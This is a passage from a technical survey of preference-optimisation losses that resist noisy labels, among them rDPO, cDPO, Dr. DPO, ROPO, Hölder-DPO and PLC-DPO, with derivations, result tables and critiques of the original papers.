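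### Deriving the rDPO loss

Let $m^*$ be the margin in the true direction. The clean loss, which DPO would have on a correct label, is $\ell(m^*)$. The observed margin $m$ equals $m^*$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The aim is to find a combination $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$ that averages to the clean loss. Its average over the flips is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]\,\ell(m^*)+\big[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\ell(-m^*).$$

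The first bracket must therefore equal 1 and the second must equal 0. Solving the two equations gives $a=(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $b=-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the result is the rDPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The derivation also proves that the loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the flips equals the clean loss for any fixed model and any flip rate below one half. Natarajan and colleagues published the same correction for ordinary classification in 2013. The correction also works for other pairwise losses, and Shashidhar and colleagues later used it for 2D-DPO.

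Take a pair with a true margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%:

| Loss | Correct label (80%) | Flipped label (20%) | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Only rDPO's mean equals the clean loss of 0.313. It gets there by widening the gap between the two labels, while cDPO narrows it.

The same substitution as before turns the rDPO loss into $\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}m$. rDPO therefore subtracts a multiple of the margin from the DPO loss, whereas cDPO adds one. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) found this relation in classification in *To Smooth or Not?* and called rDPO's type of correction "negative label smoothing". At a flip rate of 20%, rDPO amounts to training towards a preference of 133% for the chosen response and −33% for the rejected one.

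### What unbiasedness costs

The gradient weight of rDPO is $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table below shows the weights once the model has reached a margin of 3 in the true direction, with 20% of labels flipped. The last column is 0.8 times the weight of a correct pair minus 0.2 times the weight of a flipped one.

| Method | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Net push in the true direction |
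|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.953 | −0.153 |
| cDPO | −0.153 | 0.753 | −0.273 |
| rDPO | 0.381 | 1.286 | 0.047 |

The net push of rDPO is 0.047, the same as DPO would have on clean labels. But rDPO gives flipped pairs more weight than DPO does, and relies on the correct pairs to outweigh them.

On a single pair, the rDPO loss has no lower bound. As the margin grows, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero and the other term keeps falling. At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 10, the loss is −3.33 and the gradient weight is still 0.33, compared with about 0.00005 for DPO. The rDPO weight never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 2 at a flip rate of 40%. Training can therefore settle only where the gradients from different pairs cancel. Otherwise, it continues until the developers stop it.

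The corrected loss is also noisier. For a given model and pair, its standard deviation over the flips is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\;|m|}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times that of the DPO loss on the same noisy labels. The factor is 1.67 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%.

It appears again in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound. For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ parameters, apart from normalisation, the expected reward after training on $n$ pairs falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of order

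$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is large when the reference model's responses cover the possible responses poorly, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that can occur. Keeping the bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as with clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. Im and Li's theorem for standard DPO has the same dependence on the flip rate, so the bounds give no reason to think that rDPO needs fewer pairs than DPO to learn the right order. rDPO's advantage is that it also recovers the right size of margin, given enough data.

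The bound requires a known flip rate and responses that cover every direction in the space of features. For neural networks, the corresponding bound on the parameters' error includes a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow. Fine-tuning all of GPT-2 Large's roughly 770 million parameters on 10,000 pairs also makes the ratio $d/n$ about 77,000, which makes the bound too large to be informative.

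### Why an unbiased loss can still memorise errors

The proof of unbiasedness holds the model fixed and averages over possible flips. But during training the flips have already happened, and the optimiser fits the model to them. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, calls this problem the "memorization paradox". The proof assumes that the model's prediction is unrelated to the error in the label, which is false for a model that has memorised the label.

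To see the effect on rDPO, suppose the model can set each pair's margin freely, and a share $s$ of the labels on one pair favours a given response. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

$$\sigma(m)=\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a flip rate of 20% and many labels per pair, the correction works as intended. A response with a true preference of 75% is preferred in 65% of the observed labels, and the formula turns 0.65 back into 0.75. With only one label, $s$ is 1 for the chosen response and the formula gives 1.33. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the margin grows without limit in the direction of the label, even if the label is wrong. DPO also has no finite best margin in this case, but its gradient shrinks towards zero as it fits the pair, while rDPO's does not.

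A few labels per pair do not remove the problem. When each of five labels flips with probability 20%, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If three of the five are wrong, the better response has 40% of the labels, and rDPO lowers its preference probability to 33%.

Liu proves a general version for classifiers that memorise their training targets. For an example with $l$ labels, each wrong with probability $e$, a correction of the rDPO type beats memorising the raw labels with a probability of at least

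$$1-\exp\!\big(-2l(\tfrac12-e)^2\big).$$

At an error rate of 20%, this guarantees an improvement with 59% probability for five labels and 97% for twenty. Label smoothing gives a smaller error than the correction when most of an example's labels are wrong, and a larger one when most are right. Liu therefore considers smoothing safer for examples with few labels.

Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, which is the worst case in this analysis unless the model generalises across similar pairs. Wei and colleagues found that neither type of smoothing was always better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 20% of labels wrong, ordinary smoothing reached 90.2% accuracy, negative smoothing 89.1% and plain training 86.5%. With 60% wrong, the figures were 75.0%, 77.8% and 74.0%. They also found that negative smoothing could get stuck in poor solutions, and that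 training with the plain loss first helped.

### The original experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with a known reward. They gave GPT-2 Large, already fine-tuned on film reviews from IMDb, the first 20 tokens of a review to continue, with the aim of making the review positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers generated four continuations per opening, formed all six pairs and kept those whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 pairs. The mean rewards were:

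| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

IPO, which uses a squared loss, finished at 0.82, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, finished at 0.90. DPO's final scores had a standard deviation of 0.32, about what one would expect if one review in eight scored near zero and the rest near one.

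cDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO, as the ideal margins of 0.08 and 0.41 at this flip rate would suggest. Part of rDPO's lead may come from the size of its updates. At the start of training the gradient weights are 2.5 for rDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 0.1 for cDPO, though common optimisers rescale gradients and remove much of this difference. Slow learning also can't explain why DPO's reward fell between steps 200 and 400.

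The researchers also applied the corrections to the reward model in RLHF, then used it to train a policy with PPO. The mean reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO-style correction. Smoothing helped the reward model although it hurt DPO, and Wang and colleagues had also found it useful for reward models. This difference may arise because PPO keeps optimising a reward even when its differences are small, whereas in DPO the smoothed margin itself determines how far the model moves.

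These experiments suit rDPO unusually well because the flips were independent of the text, their rate was known, and the researchers had removed the close pairs. Training ran for a thousand steps of 16 pairs, which is only 1.6 passes through the data, so the model had little time to memorise it. The results confirm that the correction works when its assumptions hold, at a flip rate well above the estimates for real datasets.

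The test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues is closer to practice, because the researchers added no errors and didn't know the flip rate. They tried rDPO with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and chose 10% because it gave the best ranking accuracy on part of the test set. They then trained DPO, and cDPO with the same 10%, on the same data. Llama-2-13B-chat judged the responses of GPT-2 Large, and GPT-4 judged those of Llama-2-7B, in both cases against the dataset's chosen responses. The improvements in judged win rate over the model before preference training were:

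| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The percentages appear to be relative gains, and the paper doesn't give the win rates behind them. If Llama-2-7B had started at a 40% win rate, DPO would have raised it to 58.3% and rDPO to 60.5%. The paper calls rDPO's lead significant but reports no margin of error, and the researchers tuned the flip rate for rDPO only. Later papers, including *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use both corrections as baselines.

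### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Suppose that 80% of error-free labels would favour a response and that 10% of labels flip, so that 74% of the observed labels favour it. With unlimited data, the two methods would arrive at the following preference probabilities, depending on the flip rate the developers assume:

| Assumed flip rate | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard DPO) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
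| 10% (correct) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 30% | no finite margin | 0.60 |

The better response stays ahead in every row, so a wrong rate mainly affects the size of the margin. For rDPO, assuming too low a rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place. Assuming too high a rate makes the model overconfident, and if the rate is high enough, the margin has no finite target even with unlimited data. At an assumed rate of 20%, this already happens for every pair on which more than 87.5% of error-free labels would agree. A low rate is therefore safer for developers who are unsure, because guessing too high is likely to do more harm.

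Wei and colleagues show how badly the corrected loss can behave when the assumed flip rate is wrong. On Waveform, a small classification dataset, the training loss on clean labels was 0.18. Correcting for the true flip rate gave losses of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19 at 10%, 20% and 30% flips. When 10% of labels were flipped, assuming 20% gave a loss of −28, and assuming 30% gave −61,893. When 20% were flipped, assuming 10% gave 0.44, still better than the 0.54 without correction.

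A runaway loss does not always ruin a classifier. On another small dataset, Splice, a correction equivalent to an assumed flip rate of 44% cut accuracy on clean data from 97.6% to 94.3%, but with 40% of labels flipped it raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.5%. A runaway loss probably does more harm to a language model, because a larger margin moves the model further from the reference model and changes the text it writes.

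### Estimating the flip rate

Labels alone don't determine the flip rate. If 80% of labels favour a response, raters might truly prefer it 80% of the time with no labels flipped, or always prefer it with 20% of labels flipped. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a carefully relabelled sample or pairs whose right answer is beyond dispute. Repeated labels help only in part, since raters can disagree because their tastes differ as well as because one made a mistake.

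Without such information, developers can try several rates and compare the models on held-out pairs, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did. The held-out labels contain errors too, but if the errors are random, the best model still scores highest on average, because a model with a true ranking accuracy of $A$ has an expected measured accuracy of $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)A$. The errors do shrink the measured differences between models, so the test set must be larger to detect them. High ranking accuracy also doesn't guarantee better text.

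Huang and colleagues instead estimate the smoothing rate during training. Their method groups pairs by the model's confidence and sets each group's rate to the share of past labels that differed from the model's prediction, provided that share is below one half. This takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the predictions. They report results competitive with DPO for models of 7 and 15 billion parameters. The estimate will be too low if the model has memorised wrong labels, because its predictions will then match them.

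TRL, a widely used training library, lets the user choose the flip rate. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists rDPO as the "robust" loss, which accepts any rate that is at least zero and below one half. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the same setting controls cDPO and defaults to zero, which makes either method equivalent to standard DPO.

Even a correct average rate can be wrong for most pairs. If 5% of labels are wrong on clear pairs and 35% on close ones, a single rate of 20% overcorrects the clear pairs and undercorrects the close ones. Nor can any single rate remove a bias in one direction, such as errors that favour longer responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, and can reverse the direction of training when that probability exceeds one half.

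## Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO: reducing the pull of suspicious pairs

Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO use the model's own margin to identify labels that may be wrong, whereas conservative DPO and rDPO treat every label as equally likely to be wrong. If the model strongly prefers the response that the label marks as rejected, the label may be an error, so these methods give the pair less weight. Developers don't have to supply a flip rate, but each method has a setting that controls how strongly it discounts these pairs.

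### Dr. DPO and its second temperature

Standard DPO minimises the plain average of $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ over the pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a different kind of average, which they call distributionally robustifying DPO, or Dr. DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}\right]=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right].$$

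The constant $\beta'$ is a second temperature, separate from DPO's beta. When the loss is differentiated, the logarithm contributes one over the expectation and the exponential reproduces itself. The result is the DPO gradient with each pair multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right]}.$$

These weights average 1, so Dr. DPO shifts influence from pairs whose labels are improbable under the model to pairs whose labels are probable. For two pairs with $\log\sigma(m)$ values of −0.1 and −1.0, the weights are 2.0 and 0.0 when $\beta'$ is 0.1, and 1.42 and 0.58 at the default of 1. As $\beta'$ grows, all weights approach 1 and the method reduces to DPO. The full gradient weight, $w\,\sigma(-m)$, peaks at a margin of $-\log\beta'$, which is zero at the default setting. The method adds one line of code, which averages over the current batch, so a pair's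 weight also depends on the other pairs in the batch.

The name comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of its data within a set distance of the original. Wu and colleagues start from

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log\sigma(m)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\eta',$$

where $P$ is the dataset and $Q$ a reweighted version of it. With $\beta'$ as the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the best $Q$ gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\log\sigma(m)/\beta'}$, which is $w$. Putting this $Q$ back into the objective, with the constraint priced at $\beta'$, and reversing the sign gives the Dr. DPO loss.

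Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case, but $\log\sigma(m)$ is high when the model agrees with the label, so the maximum picks out the *most* favourable reweighting. A real worst case would maximise the loss. With $\beta'$ at 1, its gradient weight would be proportional to $e^{-m}$, so a pair at a margin of −4 would get 55 times the weight of one at zero, and wrong labels would do more harm than they do in DPO. Dr. DPO helps with flipped labels because, contrary to its name, it gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model disagrees with. The paper's guarantee has the same sign problem. It is stated as an upper bound on the loss over an ideal, correctly ranked dataset, but the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which gives a lower bound on the loss.

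### The flip test

Wu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data for one pass, with beta at 0.1 and $\beta'$ at 1, after flipping up to 40% of the training labels. The ranking accuracies on held-out pairs were:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 62.27% | 61.28% | 58.54% | 55.23% |
| rDPO | 64.37% | 62.72% | 62.53% | 60.56% | 57.11% |
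| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 65.38% | 64.19% | 62.65% | 58.83% |

Dr. DPO is ahead of DPO at every flip rate, but it drops almost as much, by 7.4 points compared with 8.4. Most of its lead at 40% flips was already present with no added flips. Wu and colleagues take the lead on the original data as a sign that the dataset already contained errors, which is likely. But a small model could also gain from ignoring pairs that are just too hard for it, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

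Dr. DPO's advantage is larger in the win rates judged by GPT-4, which compared each model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0% when 40% of labels were flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. A second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7 showed a smaller rise for Dr. DPO, from 53.6% to 56.7%. Flipping labels should not improve a model, so these figures are probably quite noisy, and the 12.7-point lead at 40% flips is best taken as a rough indication. On Llama-2-13B, the judged win rates were 63.7% for Dr. DPO, 60.5% for rDPO and 59.1% for DPO.

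### ROPO: a flatter loss and a filter

Liang and colleagues, whose experiments with flipped labels supplied much of the evidence on standard DPO, designed ROPO (robust preference optimisation) to discount suspicious pairs and also remove the worst of them. Its loss adds a bounded term to DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

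The constant $\alpha$, 14 in the main experiments, sets the importance of the new term. A pair's gradient weight is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big].$$

The fraction in front scales the highest possible weight to 1. With $\alpha$ at 14, the weight peaks at a margin of about −0.14. Below that it falls, but it levels off at 0.25 instead of reaching zero, because part of the DPO loss remains. Liang and colleagues kept that part because it gives less extreme preferences, which they think may help to avoid discrimination against minorities, and because its strong response to disagreement can be useful when the labels are clean.

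ROPO derives its filter by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixing the sum of the weights, and minimising the total weighted loss over both the weights and the model. For a fixed model, this loss is lowest when the pairs with the lowest losses get weight 1 and the rest get 0. ROPO therefore alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest losses. In the main experiments, it drops 20% of the pairs.

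Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, so ROPO builds a replacement pair. The model writes several new responses to the prompt, and ROPO pairs each of them with each of the two original responses, always labelling the original as better. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This needs no outside judge, but it assumes that even the worse original response is better than what the model writes.

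With GPT-4 as the judge and the same opponents as before, ROPO's win rates were:

| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Lead over DPO, no added flips | Lead over DPO, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 16.0 | 26.2 |
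| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 22.0 | 44.0 |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, while DPO lost between 4 and 22. ROPO also kept improving with longer training. On Llama-2-7B summaries with the same share of flipped labels, its win rate rose from 70.8% after two passes through the data to 79.2% after three, while DPO's fell from 35.2% to 33.6%.

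Not all of this is resistance to noise, because ROPO also trains on new responses that DPO never sees. Liang and colleagues measured the parts separately for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filter and replacements | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

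At 40% flips, the new loss adds 3.7 points and the filter adds 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part. With no added flips, the loss and the filter together score 1.2 points below DPO, so ROPO's small lead comes from the replacements. There is no such breakdown for the summaries, where the leads are largest, so it is unknown how much of the 44 points comes from the new data.

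### Hölder-DPO: a pull that returns to zero

In robust statistics, a method is "redescending" if the influence of an observation returns to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set out to give DPO this property. They start from the fact that minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising a KL divergence between the data and the model's preference probabilities. The KL divergence grows without limit when the model gives an observed label a probability near zero, so a few impossible-looking labels can dominate it. Hölder-DPO replaces it with the density power divergence, a robust alternative from 1998, which they approximate by

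$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{H}}=-(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}\big].$$

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a gradient weight of

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^2.$$

At a very negative margin, $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ is close to zero, and so is the pull. By default $\gamma$ is 2, and the pull is strongest at a margin of zero. A larger $\gamma$ moves the peak to $\log(\gamma/2)$, so even mild disagreement greatly reduces a pair's weight.

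Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier variant of DPO redescends. This is correct for DPO, cDPO and rDPO, whose weights approach 1, $1-\varepsilon$ and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For Dr. DPO, the proof questionably computes the average in the denominator of $w$ over the flipped pairs alone. If all of those pairs become extreme at once, the numerator and denominator shrink together and the average weight stays at 1. But the actual loss averages over the whole dataset, and the correct pairs keep the denominator well above zero, so Dr. DPO's pull on a flipped pair does return to zero. The comparison leaves out ROPO, whose added term also redescends, although its full loss does not.

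The table below compares the losses' gradient weights, each scaled to equal 1 at a margin of zero. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

| Margin | DPO | Dr. DPO ($\beta'=1$) | ROPO ($\alpha=14$) | Hölder-DPO ($\gamma=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
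| 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The three newer losses give the most weight to pairs with margins near zero. Once training on other pairs has pushed a flipped pair to a margin of −4, its gradient is small, so the model is less likely to memorise it.

### Finding the mislabelled pairs

After training with Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues rank the training pairs by $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the observed label. They then estimate the share of wrong labels as

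$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\overline{\sigma(m)}\;\frac{\sum\sigma(m)^{\gamma}}{\sum\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}},$$

where the bar denotes the average over pairs, and flag that share of pairs from the bottom of the ranking. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped one a probability of 0, the fraction equals 1 and the average equals the share of correct labels, so the estimate is exact. If the model gives all labels the same probability, the estimate is zero.

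They tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 Large, in a set-up modelled on the one used for rDPO. With 40% of 10,000 training pairs flipped, the results depended on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Mean reward | Estimated share flipped | Flagged pairs that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% |
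| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% |

At the default of 2, the method flagged about 2,370 pairs, including about 2,200 (55%) of the 4,000 flipped pairs. At 6, it found about 86% of the flipped pairs but also flagged nearly 700 correct ones. Developers who don't know the flip rate cannot tell from the estimate alone which setting to trust.

Hölder-DPO earned a higher mean reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. This conflicts with the rDPO paper, where rDPO reached 0.99 at 40% flips. One possible reason is that Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes through the data instead of 1.6, which gives rDPO more time to memorise flipped labels.

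With 40% of labels flipped in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, Hölder-DPO's judged win rates on two larger models were 63.1% for Ministral-8B and 64.7% for the 12-billion-parameter NeMo. Dr. DPO reached 60.6% and 62.0%, and DPO 58.0% and 60.2%. The paper calls its judge GPT-4 but lists GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.

Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic's dialogues in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses. This is probably an easy case, because a model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style and then spot any pair in which GPT-4's response is labelled as rejected.

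### A split vote becomes unanimous

Discounting pairs whose labels disagree with the model also changes what it learns when raters genuinely disagree. With $\beta'$ at 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss means maximising the average of $\sigma(m)$, and so does minimising ROPO's added term. Liang and colleagues prove that the model minimising ROPO's term assigns a preference probability of 1 to the response most raters prefer, however narrow the majority, as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. They present this as noise tolerance, because the minimiser is the same with and without flips. Hölder-DPO has the same minimiser at its default setting.

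With unlimited data, a response that wins a given share of the observed labels ends up with these preference probabilities:

| Loss | 42% of labels | 60% of labels | 80% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| ROPO, $\alpha=14$ | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the true preference is nearly unanimous and the 20% of dissenting labels are mistakes, moving from 0.80 towards 1 corrects the error. But if three raters in five really do prefer one response and two prefer the other, moving from 0.60 towards 1 expresses more certainty than the labels support. The 42% column is the earlier case in which a bias towards long responses leaves a better short response with a minority of the labels. DPO learns a slight preference for the wrong response, and the losses that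 discount disagreement make that preference strong.

### Hard pairs look like wrong ones

How good a sign of error is disagreement? Suppose the model's preference probabilities are exactly right and labels flip at random at a rate $\varepsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular label is flipped is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

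At a flip rate of 20%, the probability that a label is flipped is 93% for a margin of −4 but only 40% for a margin of −1. At a flip rate of 10%, the probabilities are 86% and 23%. A large negative margin from an accurate model is therefore good evidence of a labelling error, but most labels with a small negative margin are correct.

The more serious problem is that a model in training is not accurate. At the first step every margin is zero, so the losses have no basis for discounting any pair. The margins that appear next reflect whatever pattern is easiest to learn. Suppose confident answers win most of the pairs in a dataset, and the model learns this early. A pair in which the rater rightly preferred "I'm not sure" to a confident falsehood then gets a negative margin. DPO would give that pair extra weight, and so might teach the model the exception. Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO give it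 less weight, and its influence shrinks further as the general pattern pushes its margin down. A flipped pair with the same margin gets the same treatment, because the weight depends only on the pair's margin and, in Dr. DPO, the margins of the other pairs in the batch.

Hölder-DPO's estimate of the error rate has the same weakness. In a dataset with no wrong labels, the model might give 80% of the labels a probability of 0.9 and the other 20%, which are hard for it, a probability of 0.1. With $\gamma = 2$, the estimated error rate would be 17.6%. Fujisawa and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a model close to the truth gives flipped labels almost no probability, and that the model can represent the true preferences.

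ROPO's theory relies on a similar condition. Liang and colleagues show that DPO's loss separates flipped from correct pairs only if the model is already close to its ideal. If 30% of labels flip and 60% of raters truly prefer the better response, the model's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of that ideal. ROPO's added term allows 50 points, but its ideal probabilities are 0 and 1, so the model must still already rank the two responses correctly, which it may not do on a hard pair.

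For any given model, the DPO loss and the ROPO loss also rank the pairs identically, since both fall steadily as the margin rises. ROPO filters better only because training with its loss produces a better model for filtering. Liang and colleagues examined the 20% of pairs with the highest losses in their summarisation data. Flipped pairs made up 60% of this group under ROPO and 34% under DPO. The other 40% of the pairs marked for removal under ROPO still had their original labels, although some of those labels may have been wrong from the start.

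ROPO starts filtering only after the model has had some training, and Hölder-DPO ranks the pairs only at the end of training. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that filtering can discard important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, and they introduced the replacement pairs for that reason. A replacement pair keeps the prompt but loses the information in the original label, and choosing the candidate with the lowest loss favours easy pairs. Liang and colleagues recommend against filtering much more than 20% of pairs. They list the fixed share as a limitation, because ROPO drops that share even from a clean dataset.

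Wu and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguity by masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens in Anthropic's data. Dr. DPO's ranking accuracy was higher than DPO's in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This is mildly reassuring, but masking makes a pair less informative, whereas the worry is about pairs that are informative *because* the model gets them wrong. Tests with random flips don't address this worry either, because they flip easy and hard pairs alike, and a margin detects flipped easy pairs best.

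The strongest practical reply comes from data that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's original dialogues, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs, which may have included hard pairs as well as wrong ones, raised the judged win rate of every method they tried. DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO on the full data.

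The two flagged pairs printed in the paper show why a higher win rate may not be enough. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses help, but the rejected one gives more detail. Fujisawa and colleagues count the label as an error because the rater rejected the more informative answer. But the rater may well have preferred the other answer because it was less harmful, and the dataset's labels are meant to cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness. If the method removes many such pairs, the remaining data will favour helpfulness, and an overall win rate won't show whether the model has become more likely to help people spy.

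Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority view in the data as the target and minority views as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, but inappropriate and potentially harmful where opinions legitimately differ. For those cases, they recommend methods that protect under-represented groups of raters.

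## PLC-DPO and RW-DPO: judging each label during training

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO use the model's margin during training to decide how far to trust each pair's label, and both can reverse a label if the margin conflicts with it strongly enough. Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO can reduce the influence of a suspicious label, but they never train on the opposite one. Reversing a wrong label turns a harmful pair into a useful one, but reversing a correct label introduces a new error.

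### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), where PLC stands for posterior label correction, treats each label as clean, flipped or tied. A clean label is right, a flipped label should be reversed, and a tied label belongs to a pair with no clear winner.

Margins tend to grow during training, so the method first puts each one on a common scale:

$$z=\frac{m-\mu}{s},$$

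where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins. It then gives the three states weights that add up to 1, in the proportions

$$q_{\text{clean}}:q_{\text{flip}}:q_{\text{tie}}\;=\;b_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}\;:\;b_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}\;:\;b_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}.$$

The constants $b$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ (0.55 and 1.15 in the main experiments) control how sharply the weights respond to the margin. With equal starting weights, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation below the average counts as 91% flipped, 6% tied and 2% clean.

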